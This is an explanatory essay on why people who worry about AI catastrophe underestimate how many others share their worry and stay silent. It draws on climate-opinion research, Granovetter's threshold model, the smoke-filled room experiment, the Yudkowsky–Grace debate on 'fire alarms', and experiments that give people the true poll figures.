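The evidence that real news has this bias is mixed. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* partly blames media attention to people who deny climate change. But a recent study of American television found no clear tilt against climate policies overall. Coverage was overwhelmingly positive on some channels, such as CNN, and overwhelmingly critical on Fox News. Social media may be less balanced than television because people with extreme views post more. News can also make opinion seem evenly split by presenting an issue as a fight between two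 camps, which would add to the pull toward the middle.

The most visible people can also be on the liberal side. In a study published in 1972, students at Vassar College, which had a liberal reputation, overestimated how liberal their peers were. The researcher attributed this to a conspicuous minority of very liberal students and staff. The finding is also evidence against the idea that perceptions always lag social change.

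Whether people overestimate or underestimate worry about AI catastrophe should depend on whose views they see most. People who mostly see executives and enthusiasts praising new products should underestimate it, while people who see many warnings about extinction could overestimate it. A researcher could test this by recording what participants read about AI and comparing it with their guesses about how many others worry.

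### Projecting one's own view

People who are unworried about AI may assume that others are unworried too, but this projection alone can produce only a limited error. With 73% of people worried, the mean guess would still be about 53% if every unworried person guessed that nobody was worried and everyone else guessed correctly.

In the climate data, projection explains the differences between people better than the error they share. Sparkman and colleagues estimated that very conservative Americans' guesses about concern and policy support were 33 percentage points too low on average, and very liberal Americans' guesses were 22 points too low. Projection may well account for the 11-point difference, but it cannot explain why very liberal people, most of whom presumably supported the policies, also guessed much too low.

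Powdthavee and Geiger tested eight national traits as predictors of how willing people thought others in their country were to give 1% of their income. The strongest predictor by far was how willing people in that country actually were. People may project their own willingness onto others, or they may have some idea of what their compatriots think. Either way, guesses averaged almost 29 points below actual willingness, so something else was lowering them.

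Some people may assume that few others share their views, which is the opposite of projecting. Sparkman and colleagues mention research suggesting that many liberals think their opinions are rarer than they are. If people who worry about AI take pride in seeing a danger that others miss, they may underestimate how many people share their worry. The surveys on future generations offer some evidence against this, because the people who felt the strongest duty to future generations gave higher estimates of others' support than everyone else did.

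### A motive for pessimism

Law and colleagues, who studied concern for future generations, suggest that underestimating others' concern can also be comforting. When a government does little about a problem, it may be easier to believe that few people want action than that the system ignores what most people want. They draw on system justification theory, the idea that people are motivated to see existing institutions as legitimate.

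People greatly misjudged how popular policies for future generations were, which gives some indirect support to the idea that motives play a part. Most of those policies were popular in both parties, so like-minded friends and partisan news should have misled people less than they do on climate, yet the errors were no smaller. However, the pull of guesses toward the middle and a lack of conversation about future generations could also explain these errors, and the researchers call for further work on the role of motives.

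The theory implies that, among people who think the government has done little about AI, those who most want to trust it should be the most likely to underestimate public worry. People who already believe that technology companies control politicians would have less need for a comforting explanation of its inaction. A survey could test this by asking about trust in government, but it would have to account for the fact that trusting people may also be less worried about AI and assume others feel the same.

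### How a survey could separate the causes

A survey could distinguish several of these causes by asking people to guess how many others are concerned about extinction and how many think it likely. If guesses are pulled toward the middle, people should underestimate the concerned majority and overestimate the minority who think extinction likely. If people judge by how little they hear, they should underestimate both groups. If they judge by like-minded friends, they should overestimate the majority, guessing 77% in the example above, and underestimate the 27% minority, guessing about 23%.

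The survey should also ask participants to estimate shares that have nothing to do with AI, such as the percentage of Americans who own a dog. Errors on those questions would show how much people's guesses lean toward the middle of the scale in general, and the researcher could subtract that effect before looking for a cause specific to AI. If people guessed 60% for a concern that 73% share, and underestimated dog ownership by the same amount when its true share was similar, the general tendency would explain nearly all of the error about AI.

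## How people who are in the majority come to stay silent

When people take silence for lack of concern, their mistake can produce more silence. At the family dinner, this would happen in five steps:

1. The woman who worries about AI notices that nobody else brings it up.
2. She infers that few of the guests share her worry.
3. She expects to look foolish if she mentions it.
4. She says nothing.
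5. The other worried guests notice her silence and make the same inference about her.

The loop then repeats, although nobody at the table has lied or changed their mind. It resembles the "spiral of silence", Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory that people speak less when they think they are in the minority, which makes their view seem even rarer. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think*, the lead researcher of the 11-country climate study argues that people can break the spiral only by speaking up.

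Any of the steps could fail. The woman may assume the others are worried but tired, or she may not mind looking foolish. The most direct evidence on the third and fourth steps comes from research on students and climate change.

### What students expected from talking about climate change

In *Climate of silence*, Geiger and Swim (2016) tested whether students at Pennsylvania State University who misjudged their peers' concern about climate change were less willing to discuss it. (Nathaniel Geiger is not the Geiger who led the 11-country study.) At the time, only about a quarter of Americans said they regularly discussed climate change.

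The researchers first screened 1,148 students. Each student chose one of six descriptions of their own view: 11% were very concerned, 27% concerned, 27% cautious, 26% disengaged, 6% doubtful and 3% nonbelievers. The students also picked the graph they thought best showed other students' opinions. In an earlier pilot with 89 students, only 30% had recognised that most students were on the concerned side.

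For the first study, researchers recruited 305 students who did not doubt climate change themselves. About six weeks after the screening, the students imagined working in the library with four classmates on a project for an English course. In the scenario, the group gets distracted and starts talking about the weather, and the student thinks of mentioning climate change. The students rated how likely they would be to discuss it, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely), and used a similar scale to rate how likely they would be to come across as competent and as warm.

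| What the student believed about other students | Willingness to discuss climate change | Expectation of seeming competent |
|---|---|---|
| Most are concerned | −0.23 | 0.81 |
| Most are in the middle | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| They are split between extremes | −0.44 | 0.69 |
| Most doubt climate change | −0.85 | 0.46 |

Students who thought most of their peers doubted climate change were 0.62 points less willing to discuss it than students who thought most were concerned. The other two groups did not differ clearly from the students who thought most were concerned. All four groups averaged below zero, so even students who knew their peers were concerned leaned slightly against raising the subject. Beliefs about peers explained only about 3% of the variation in willingness.

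Geiger and Swim counted "most are concerned" as the only accurate answer, but it is accurate only if cautious students count as concerned. Cautious and disengaged students together made up 53% of those screened, so a student could reasonably think that most peers were in the middle. Students who thought most of their peers doubted climate change were clearly wrong, since 9% did. Only that belief was associated with markedly less willingness to talk. If the same holds for AI, the woman at dinner will be more reluctant to speak when she thinks the guests would dismiss her worry than when she thinks they have no opinion.

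The students seemed to fear losing respect more than being disliked. Those who thought their peers were doubtful about climate change expected to seem less competent, but not less warm. Geiger and Swim suggest that this is because climate change is a scientific subject, on which people can easily seem ignorant. AI is also technical, so people may fear seeming ignorant about it too. The fear of being disliked could be stronger among relatives than it was in these studies, because relatives will meet again.

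By the researchers' estimate, expected loss of respect explained only a small part of the silence, 0.09 of the 0.62 points, or about a seventh. Even students who thought most of their peers were doubtful expected, on average, to seem fairly competent, so it is too strong to say they expected to look foolish. The students rated their willingness and their expected competence in the same survey, and someone who dislikes discussing science may give low answers to both.

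Students' beliefs about the American public had no detectable link with their willingness to talk. This matters for AI because most polls measure national opinion. Someone who learns that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI threatening human survival still has to guess what the people around them think.

### An experiment with a false graph

In their second study, Geiger and Swim changed what students believed about their classmates' concern. They brought 194 students to a classroom in groups of 11 to 24 and had them report their own concern about climate change with electronic clickers. The experimenter then presented an invented graph as a summary of the class's answers. The graph showed most of the class as concerned in some sessions and as unconcerned in others. The experimenter also told students that concern had been rising or falling over the years. Students then learned they were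 about to discuss climate change in small groups, and rated their willingness to take part.

Students were more willing to speak when the graph showed a class that shared their view, and the effect was about equally large for concerned and doubtful students. Students also expected to seem more competent when the class appeared to agree with them. Whether concern was supposedly rising or falling made no difference.

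This is stronger evidence than the first study's, because the researchers randomly assigned each student a graph and the students expected a real conversation. But every student saw a graph, so we can't tell whether the graph of a concerned class encouraged concerned students or the graph of an unconcerned class discouraged them. Only the first effect would show that learning others are concerned makes people more willing to talk. The researchers conclude that correcting pluralistic ignorance increases willingness to talk, but a comparison between two invented graphs isn't enough to establish that.

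Everyone in a session saw the same graph, and there were at most 17 sessions. The analysis treated the students as if each had received a graph independently, so it may understate how much a few unusually talkative classes could have affected the results. The researchers also reported how willing students were to talk, not how much they said in the discussions that followed.

### Who would speak if they knew the true figure

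People differ in how much agreement they need before they speak. The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group they would have to see join first. He imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot alone, one will riot after seeing one other person do it, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, then the third, until all 100 are rioting.

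If somebody who needs to see two rioters takes the place of the person who needs to see one, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but one produces 100 rioters and the other produces one. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does. By the same logic, a quiet town could be full of people who are nearly ready to talk about AI.

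The idea needs a small change to fit conversation, because people often have to guess what others think before anyone has spoken. Suppose each worried person speaks only if they believe that the share of people who agree is at least some threshold, which varies from person to person. Take a town of 100 people, 73 of whom are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, as in Quinnipiac's poll. Everyone in the town believes that only 45% are concerned (an invented figure, since nobody has measured what people believe about this). Ten of the 73 speak whatever others think, and the thresholds of the other 63 are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

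| Agreement needed before speaking | Number of worried people | If they believe 45% agree | If they believe 73% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Speak | Speak |
| Up to 45% | 28 | Speak | Speak |
| Between 45% and 73% | 18 | Silent | Speak |
| More than 73% | 17 | Silent | Silent |
| Total who speak | | 38 | 56 |

While people believe the lower figure, 35 of the 73 worried people keep quiet. Correcting the figure would lead 18 of them to speak up. The other 17 would still keep quiet, because they would speak only if more people agreed with them than actually do. The correction could also silence some of the 27 unworried people, who would learn that fewer people agree with them than they thought. The doubtful students in the classroom experiment were similarly less willing to talk when the class seemed concerned.

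With other thresholds, the same correction could lead all 63 to speak, or none of them. If they all needed majority agreement before speaking, the number of people speaking would rise from 10 to 73. If they all needed only 20% agreement, they would already be speaking and the correction would change nothing. Nobody seems to have measured these thresholds for AI, so even a precise estimate of the perception gap would not show how many people would start speaking after a correction.

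The benefit could also fade. Suppose the townspeople forget the poll and go back to judging by what they hear, assuming that anyone who doesn't voice a worry isn't worried. They hear 56 people voice worry and conclude that 56% are worried, which is enough for only 45 people to speak. They then hear 45, so 38 speak, and the number keeps falling until it settles at 27. Everyone then believes that 27% are worried, which is just enough to keep the same 27 people speaking, so the town's perception gap stays at −46 points.

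This result depends on people counting the silent as unworried. If worried and unworried people were equally reluctant to give their opinions, 73% of the opinions people heard would be worried, and a listener who counted only stated opinions would correctly estimate how many people were worried. So the loop occurs only if people misread silence or if worried people are quieter than unworried ones.

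### The smoke-filled room

A similar argument became influential in the AI debate through *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When students sat in groups of three, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If each of these students had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Only 10% of students reported it when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

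Yudkowsky explains this as pluralistic ignorance. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, but the others are trying to look calm too. He thinks a fire alarm solves the problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. When the alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He argues that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work people can, will have no such alarm. Experts have often failed to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. People can also explain away any impressive result. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned largely that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Anyone who waits for an undeniable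 sign before working on AI safety will therefore probably start too late.

The essay suggests that readers can test their own hesitation to act by imagining that they believe general AI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and that everyone else believes this too and thinks it right to act. If acting now feels much easier in that case, their hesitation came from other people rather than from doubt about the date.

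Yudkowsky was writing about when researchers should start preparing, not about whether ordinary people tell others their fears. His account of embarrassment could apply to both, but his claim that no sign will ever make action socially safe is harder to extend to ordinary people. The 2023 statement on extinction risk, which many prominent AI researchers signed, probably made worry more respectable, even though it didn't settle when a catastrophe might happen.

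### Whether alarms work that way

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that even fires don't have fire alarms in Yudkowsky's sense. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, then left quickly when a person in a safety vest told them to leave. Grace suspects that alarms work mainly by waking people, making an unbearable noise, carrying the authority of whoever runs the building, or giving people a reason to leave that doesn't depend on their own judgment.

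Grace takes more seriously what she calls the "fear shame hypothesis", that people are less cautious in public because they expect others to judge them for being afraid. It fits her own experience of feeling embarrassed to wear a heavy-duty respirator when nobody around her did. But she doubts it explains everything. Participants in the smoke experiment said afterwards that they hadn't thought there was a fire. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people reacted less to an emergency when others knew about it too, even though the others couldn't see their reaction. Fear of looking panicky doesn't easily explain that result. She suggests people may also stay put because walking out seems like asking the group to follow, and it is painful when nobody does.

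Grace describes a gradual escalation instead of a single alarm. One person casually asks whether anyone can smell something. Another sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each remark lets the speaker see how others react and makes a stronger remark easier. She thinks people already talk about AI this way, and that it can lead a group to act without a moment when everyone agrees.

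Grace and Yudkowsky's disagreement resembles the difference between Granovetter's two crowds. In the first, each person's action is enough to bring in the next, as in Grace's account. In the second, at some point too few people have acted to bring in anyone else, and the group stays stuck unless something moves many people at once, as Yudkowsky thinks the alarm does. The two crowds can differ by only one person, so each account may be right for some groups. The woman at dinner can find out which kind of group she is in, at little risk, by remarking that her nephew's chatbot is a little unnerving and seeing whether anyone takes up the subject.

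In a study of video footage of public conflicts, described on the podcast Skeptoid, at least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time, and most often when many people were present. A street fight is easy to recognise, whereas smoke in a waiting room might be steam. The presence of others may therefore hold people back mainly when they are unsure what they are seeing, and in this respect the danger from AI is much more like smoke than a fight.

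### When knowing the majority view is not enough

A person can know that most people agree with them and still have a reason to keep quiet, if they think the others don't know this. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. People who each read a poll alone can learn what the majority thinks without it becoming common knowledge.

Suppose everyone in the town of 100 privately reads that 73% are worried, but assumes the others still believe the figure is 45%. Consider a man who will speak only if he expects at least half the town to voice the same worry. He now knows that most people agree with him, but he stays silent because he expects only 38 people to speak, the number who do when people believe the lower figure. If the mayor instead reads the poll aloud in the square, the man knows that everyone has heard it. He can then expect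 56 people to speak, so he speaks too.

Whether this matters depends on what people fear. If the woman at dinner fears what the guests will privately think of her, knowing that most of them agree with her should be enough, since a worried guest is unlikely to think her foolish for worrying. If she fears that nobody will back her up, she needs some reason to think that the others also know they are in the majority.

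The research at Penn State doesn't settle which fear is stronger. In the classroom experiment, the students saw the graph together while the experimenter explained it. Each knew that the others had seen it, so the experiment can't show the effect of private knowledge alone. In the library study, students had only their private beliefs about their peers. Those who thought most of their peers were concerned were less reluctant to talk, which suggests that private knowledge may help, but they still leaned slightly against raising the subject.

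Common knowledge is also easier to create in a small group. Grace expects that five people could establish that a worry isn't embarrassing much more easily than five hundred could. If one guest at a dinner table says "I worry about that too," everyone hears it and can see that the others heard it.

### Other reasons people may not talk about AI

People may also keep quiet about AI catastrophe for reasons unrelated to how others would react. Geiger and Swim acknowledge that silence about climate change may be deliberate or may reflect a lack of interest, and they call for research that separates the two. For AI, the main alternative explanations are that people seldom think about the danger, know little about it, feel that nothing can be done, or avoid thinking about death.

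Of the possible reasons for this silence, low salience has the strongest evidence. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's 2026 poll named AI as one of their top two issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In the spring of 2026, YouGov found that 61% of Americans expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. People who expect AI to change mainly other people's lives have less reason to talk about it. Most people don't seem apathetic, though, since only 11% described themselves as indifferent to advances in AI.

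People who keep quiet about AI catastrophe only for fear of embarrassment would probably still look it up in private, so internet searches offer a rough test of this explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through 2025, despite prominent warnings. This suggests that the subject wasn't much on people's minds, or that they were avoiding it. But people may have used other words or asked a chatbot, and the data predate the alarming news of autumn 2026.

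Lack of knowledge is harder to separate from the loop, because people who know little about AI have more reason to fear seeming ignorant. Pew Research Center found that 62% of adults under 30 had heard or read a lot about AI, up from a third in 2022. Among people aged 65 and over, the share rose by only 13 points. If ignorance were the main obstacle, talk about the danger should have grown fastest among young adults. But what they heard may have been about homework and image generators, which wouldn't help them explain how AI could cause extinction.

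Many people could also feel that talking is pointless. According to Gizmodo, a Pew survey from February 2026 found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively. People with that doubt may still talk about AI, for example to complain about the government. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication* cites research in which people who discussed climate change more also felt more able to do something about it. That fits the idea that hopelessness keeps people silent, but talking could equally make people feel more capable.

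The idea that people stay silent to avoid thinking about death is plausible but has the least direct support. Trippenbach and colleagues argue from older psychological research that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss or avoid messages about extinction. When they tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most. But they did not measure whether thoughts of death caused the poor result for existential risk. People may have found extinction too abstract or too unlikely, and the paper lists abstractness as a separate barrier.

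The same paper contains some evidence against the idea. Stories about young people who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots attracted great public interest, even though they are also about death, and searches about regulating AI rose at the same time. People may find one person's death easier to face than everyone's, or they may engage more with dangers they can picture. The second explanation would account for the results of the message test without fear of death.

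These reasons can also start the loop. If the guests say nothing only because AI isn't on their minds, the worried woman may mistake their silence for disagreement and stay quiet because of it. Telling her how many people worry could help her, but it would do little for a guest who hadn't been thinking about AI.

### Asking people why they keep quiet

No published poll appears to have asked how often people discuss AI catastrophe, or why they don't. The closest evidence on reasons is the Pew survey described by Gizmodo, which asked people why they don't use chatbots. Of those who gave reasons, 83% said they weren't interested, 55% said they didn't know how, and 14% thought others would judge them. Few people named social judgment, but using a chatbot is different from admitting to a fear. People may also fail to recognise or admit that others influence them, as the students in the smoke-filled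 room perhaps did when they said they hadn't thought there was a fire.

A researcher could get around this by asking about silence indirectly. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) looked for topics that members of online communities considered acceptable to discuss but felt uncomfortable giving their opinions on, and then surveyed members about how often they held back. For AI, a pollster could describe to worried people a conversation about the danger, telling a random half that most of those present share their worry and the other half that most do not. Those who fear losing respect should be much more willing to join in if told that most share their worry. Those who are uninterested or see no point in talking should be about equally unwilling in both cases.

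## What happens when people are told the true figure

No published experiment appears to have told people how many others worry about AI catastrophe, or how many want AI regulated, and then measured the effect. The evidence comes from experiments on other subjects, mostly climate change. In these, telling people the measured share who hold a view usually raised their estimates of how common the view was. It changed their own opinions in some experiments but not others, made them barely more willing to speak, and changed what they did only in some circumstances.

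### Estimates of others' views

The largest change came in an experiment on policies to protect future generations. The researchers who had found that Americans badly underestimate support for these policies recruited another 796 people through Prolific and asked them to estimate what percentage of Americans supported each of ten policies. A random half then saw bar graphs of the actual percentages, with a statement that the figures were accurate, and everyone estimated again. The average estimate rose from 51.7% to 76.3% among people who saw the graphs, while the other half's second estimates averaged 50.3%.

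This closed most of the gap, since the first estimates had been 29 to 35 points too low, depending on the policy. But the participants had just seen the graphs, so their second estimates were partly a test of memory. Some may have repeated a number they didn't believe.

People in Brazil changed their estimates less. After their 11-country climate study, Geiger and colleagues surveyed another 219 Brazilians to check whether their message had changed anyone's estimates. Among participants who themselves believed in human-caused climate change, those who read the actual share of 88% still estimated 73% on average, about 15 points too low. Those who did not read it estimated 64%.

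Disbelief is one possible reason. A participant may suspect that the pollsters reached the wrong people, or that respondents said whatever sounded responsible. She may also compromise between the poll and her own experience, which is sensible if she has met many doubters. Experimenters therefore can't assume that people accept the figure they are shown. If people's behavior doesn't change, it may be because their estimates changed too little, not because estimates don't matter.

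Passing a law seems to change estimates of public support even less than publishing a poll does. Geiger and colleagues cite an American study in which people learned that their state had passed a law requiring 100% renewable energy. Their estimates of support for the law rose by 2.5 points.

The best evidence on whether a correction lasts comes from Germany. Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues, in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, describe a survey of 2,801 people around the 2021 federal election. Half saw a page of poll results, such as 73% support for taxing aviation fuel. Two weeks later, 2,019 participants answered again. For four of the five opinions in the survey, the informed group's estimates of public support were 2 to 3 points higher than the other group's. For a tax on the emissions of all goods and services, the difference was 8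 points among the third of participants whose first estimates had been lowest. The page had not mentioned that tax, so people seem to have drawn a general conclusion about how green the public was.

However, raising estimates made the typical person's error worse for some policies, because people had already overestimated support. Before seeing any polls, the median participant thought that 47% of Germans supported the tax on goods and services, but only 41% of the uninformed group did. For a ban on new petrol and diesel cars, the median guess was 33% and actual support was 28%.

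This happened because the page's figures came from other polls with milder questions. People read that 90% of Germans thought human activity contributed to global warming, whereas 65% of the uninformed group agreed that human activity was the primary cause. Researchers could make the same mistake with AI by telling people how many others are concerned about extinction, then asking how many think it likely.

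### People's own opinions

In the experiment on future generations, the people who saw the graphs also supported the policies more strongly themselves. They averaged 5.03 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.71 in the other group. This difference (Cohen's d = 0.37) means that the average informed participant supported the policies more than about 64% of the uninformed group did.

The effect may be smaller among the general public. The same researchers didn't repeat the graph experiment with a national sample, but they did test another exercise on one. It asked participants to imagine leaving broken glass on a forest path where a child might step on it a century later, and didn't mention other people's views. The exercise raised support by 0.21 (Cohen's d) among Prolific participants, but by only 0.06 in the nationally weighted sample, an increase that could be due to chance.

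In March 2015, Mildenberger and Tingley also told a random group of Americans that 98% of the Chinese population believed global warming was happening. This raised support for the US-China climate agreement by 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was smaller among conservatives.

Americans had a practical reason to care about Chinese opinion, because an agreement is more useful if the other side keeps it. Mildenberger and Tingley attribute nearly 40% of the effect to participants' higher estimates of how many Chinese people expected China to meet its goals. But the paper reports this part as 0.09 points, about a quarter of the total effect of 0.35. The controls in that calculation may explain the discrepancy. The researchers randomised the message but not the expectations, so something else that affects both expectations and support could account for part of the link between them.

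Two larger experiments found no such change. In Germany, the page of polls had no detectable effect on people's belief in human-caused warming, their support for four climate measures or their intentions to change their own behaviour. Any effect on belief or policy support is unlikely to be much larger than a tenth of a point on the answer scales. Participants became slightly more likely to expect parliament to pass climate laws, but this effect had faded two weeks later. In the 11-country study, people who learned how many of their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change were no more willing to change how they lived, and gave government action no higher priority.

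Even when a correction changes people's opinions, it may not make them more likely to voice those opinions. Suppose 60 people in a town of 100 worry about AI catastrophe and ten of them say so. If a poll persuades five more people to worry, 65 people will worry, but perhaps still only ten will say so. An advocate of AI regulation might welcome the five converts, but for understanding pluralistic ignorance, it matters more whether the 50 silent people start to speak.

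### Willingness to speak

The 11-country study tested this more directly. The researchers reminded 3,361 people who believed in human-caused climate change of their own estimates of how many others did. A random half also saw the actual share in their country. Everyone then rated how willing they were to express their opinion on climate change among fellow citizens they didn't know.

The informed half was more willing to speak by 0.05 standard deviations. Under the statistical model, the true effect had a 90% probability of lying between −0.02 and 0.11 (the 90% credible interval). The data favour an increase over a decrease by about six to one, but the effect may be close to zero. If half of the uninformed people would speak in a given situation, about 52% of the informed people would.

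Geiger and colleagues argue that even this could matter, because the message is cheap to send to millions of people and each person who speaks makes it easier for others to speak. That is possible, but they didn't measure whether anyone's speech encouraged anyone else. As in Granovetter's crowds, one more person may bring in many others or nobody.

A correction could have a larger effect in other circumstances. Both groups already averaged about 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, so many participants had little room to become more willing. Their estimates were also not very wrong to begin with. Even in Brazil, people who believed in human-caused climate change underestimated how many others did by only 14.5 points. On average, participants already thought they were in the majority, so they learned only that it was larger than they had supposed. That would not change the behavior of people who speak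 only if they think most others agree, because they would have spoken already.

A correction would be more useful to people who worry about AI catastrophe if they wrongly think they are in the minority than if they only underestimate the size of their majority. Some evidence suggests that being in a minority matters more than how large a majority is. Barnfield and colleagues describe an American experiment in which researchers falsely told people that only a small minority believed in human-caused climate change and would consider acting on it. This made people less willing to act. Telling people that a majority would consider acting often had no effect.

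In the Penn State classroom experiment, too, most of the effect may have come from the graph showing disagreement. If so, a correction would mainly help people who feel outnumbered and do little for people who are unsure what others think.

The national figure may also have been the wrong one to give, since the Penn State students' willingness to talk was linked to their beliefs about other students, not about the American public. A national figure is more relevant in the 11-country study, which asked about speaking to strangers, than for the woman at the family dinner, who would need to know what her five relatives think.

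None of these experiments recorded whether people went on to say anything. For AI, researchers could privately ask people whether they worry about AI catastrophe, then invite them to discuss technology in small groups. Before the discussion, they would tell a random half of the groups how many of their members worry, and then count how many people in each group bring up AI catastrophe. Unlike with the students, some groups would see no figure, and every figure shown would be true.

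### Donations

Two experiments on climate donations had different results. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 6,000 Americans in April 2021. A third of the participants learned that 62% of Americans said they tried to fight global warming. Another third learned that 79% thought people should try to, and the rest received no information. Everyone then divided $450, enough to offset an average American's carbon emissions for a year, between themselves and a charity that offsets emissions.

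People who learned the 62% figure gave $12 (4.7%) more than the uninformed group, and people who learned the 79% figure gave $16 (6.3%) more, so the uninformed group must have given about $255. Donations varied widely, and the increases were only about a tenth of the standard deviation in an earlier survey. Both messages also raised support for climate policies.

However, the donations cost people less than they seem to. The researchers carried out the choices of only 25 randomly selected participants. With 6,000 people in the experiment, each had at most a 1 in 240 chance of being selected, so promising another $16 cost about seven cents on average, out of money the participants had never had.

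The increases were larger among people who doubted that climate change was real or dangerous. Without the information, these sceptics gave $142 less than people who believed in human-caused climate change. Learning that most Americans tried to fight global warming reduced the difference by 27%, or about $38. Andre and colleagues see this as a promising way to reach people who don't respond to scientific arguments. But a sceptic who gives more after hearing that most people disagree with him was not hiding his concern. He may be conforming, or he may have taken the majority's view as evidence that he was wrong.

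In their experiments, Kevin Tiede and his team told one group that 68% of people were willing to give 1% of their household income to WWF, told another that 4% had done so, and gave a third group no figure. Participants said whether they would donate and then had the chance to donate their own money. Milligan reports that the 68% figure made people more willing to donate, but actual donations did not clearly differ between the three groups. People who saw the 4% figure were no more willing to donate, sign petitions or discuss climate change than people who saw no figure.

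The University of Erfurt's account is slightly different. It says that correcting people's estimates did not increase their willingness to donate, though "willingness" may mean actual donations here. In both accounts, the corrections did not clearly increase the money people gave.

With so few donors, though, these experiments could easily have missed a modest effect. Suppose each group had 500 people, and 20 people (4%) in the uninformed group donated. If the message raised that to 30 (6%) in the informed group, the difference would not be statistically significant, even though a charity would welcome 50% more donors. Tiede also told Milligan that people might have given more if they had had more time and a choice of charity.

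The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible. A correction can make people somewhat more generous with money they will probably never receive, without making many of them give up a share of their income. Talking about AI costs no money, so it is more like the first case in that respect. But the risk of talking about it is social, and neither donation experiment involved an audience.

### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

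In Saudi Arabia, telling husbands the true figure once seems to have changed what their families did months later. Saudi husbands have traditionally had the final say on whether their wives work. In an experiment published in 2020, the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 from the same part of the city. Privately, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three quarters underestimated how many of the other men in their session agreed.

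The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of uninformed men. Three to five months later, 16% of informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of uninformed men, and 6% said their wives had been to an interview, compared with 1%.

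The share of wives who had a job outside the home rose only slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. Employers and the wives also had to agree to the job, and a few months may have been too short for a larger rise to appear. Still, the effects on applications and interviews are far larger than any effect in the climate experiments.

### A protest in Hong Kong

Learning that more people are on your side can also make you less likely to act. In 2016, Davide Cantoni and three other economists surveyed more than 1,200 students at a Hong Kong university before the annual pro-democracy march on July 1. Students said whether they planned to attend and guessed how many other students planned to. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen group that 17% of the students surveyed planned to go. Afterwards, they asked all the students whether they had gone.

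When students were told that 17% of their peers would march, those who had guessed lower became less likely to go themselves, and those who had guessed higher became more likely to go. Everyone was given the same figure, so the opposite effects are good evidence that students were responding to the change in their estimates.

One explanation is that students felt less needed when more people were going. One more person adds little to a march of 50,000, and attending takes an afternoon and may bring trouble with the police. Students may also have valued the march as a way to show their commitment, which is easier in a small crowd. Both explanations apply to protests against AI companies. People who worry about AI and learn that millions share their worry may leave it to others to write to their senators.

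### What separates the cases

Barnfield and colleagues, drawing on work by Miller and Prentice, describe three ways that learning others' views could change what people do. It could free them to act on a view they already hold, by removing the fear of disapproval. It could convince them that acting is worthwhile, because others will act too. Or it could persuade them that the others' view is right. The Hong Kong result suggests that it could also make their own action seem unnecessary.

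The table shows how the tests of behaviour and speech differed.

| What people learned | What they could do next | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Most men in their session accept women working | Sign their wives up for a job service instead of taking a gift card | Up from 23% to 32% |
| 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming | Give away part of $450 they might win | Up by $16 |
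| 68% of people are willing to give 1% of their income | Give 1% of their own income | No clear change |
| 71% to 88% of compatriots, depending on the country, believe humans contribute to climate change | Tell strangers their opinion (willingness only) | Up by 0.05 standard deviations |
| 17% of surveyed students plan to march | March the next day | Down among those who had guessed less than 17% |

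In Saudi Arabia, fear of disapproval was probably an obstacle to women working outside the home. Neighbours notice when a man's wife goes out to work, and he may worry about what they think of him. If he already wants her to have a job, learning that most of them would approve removes a reason to hold back. Nobody sees an anonymous donation in an online survey, so fear of disapproval can't be what stops people from donating, and correcting their beliefs about others can't increase donations by removing that fear.

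The Saudi men also cared about the opinions of the people the figure described, because they all lived in the same part of the city. The men could act on the figure immediately by signing up, whereas a message about how many Germans want climate action doesn't give a reader in Munich anything specific to do.

People may also respond more when the figure they are told is about the action itself. Geiger and colleagues told people what their compatriots believed about the causes of climate change, then asked them to estimate how many others would change their lifestyles or wanted government action. Those estimates rose by only about 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. Somebody can accept that nearly everyone believes in human-caused climate change and still think that few will fly less. The Saudi men, by contrast, learned how many others approved of what they were about to help their wives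 do.

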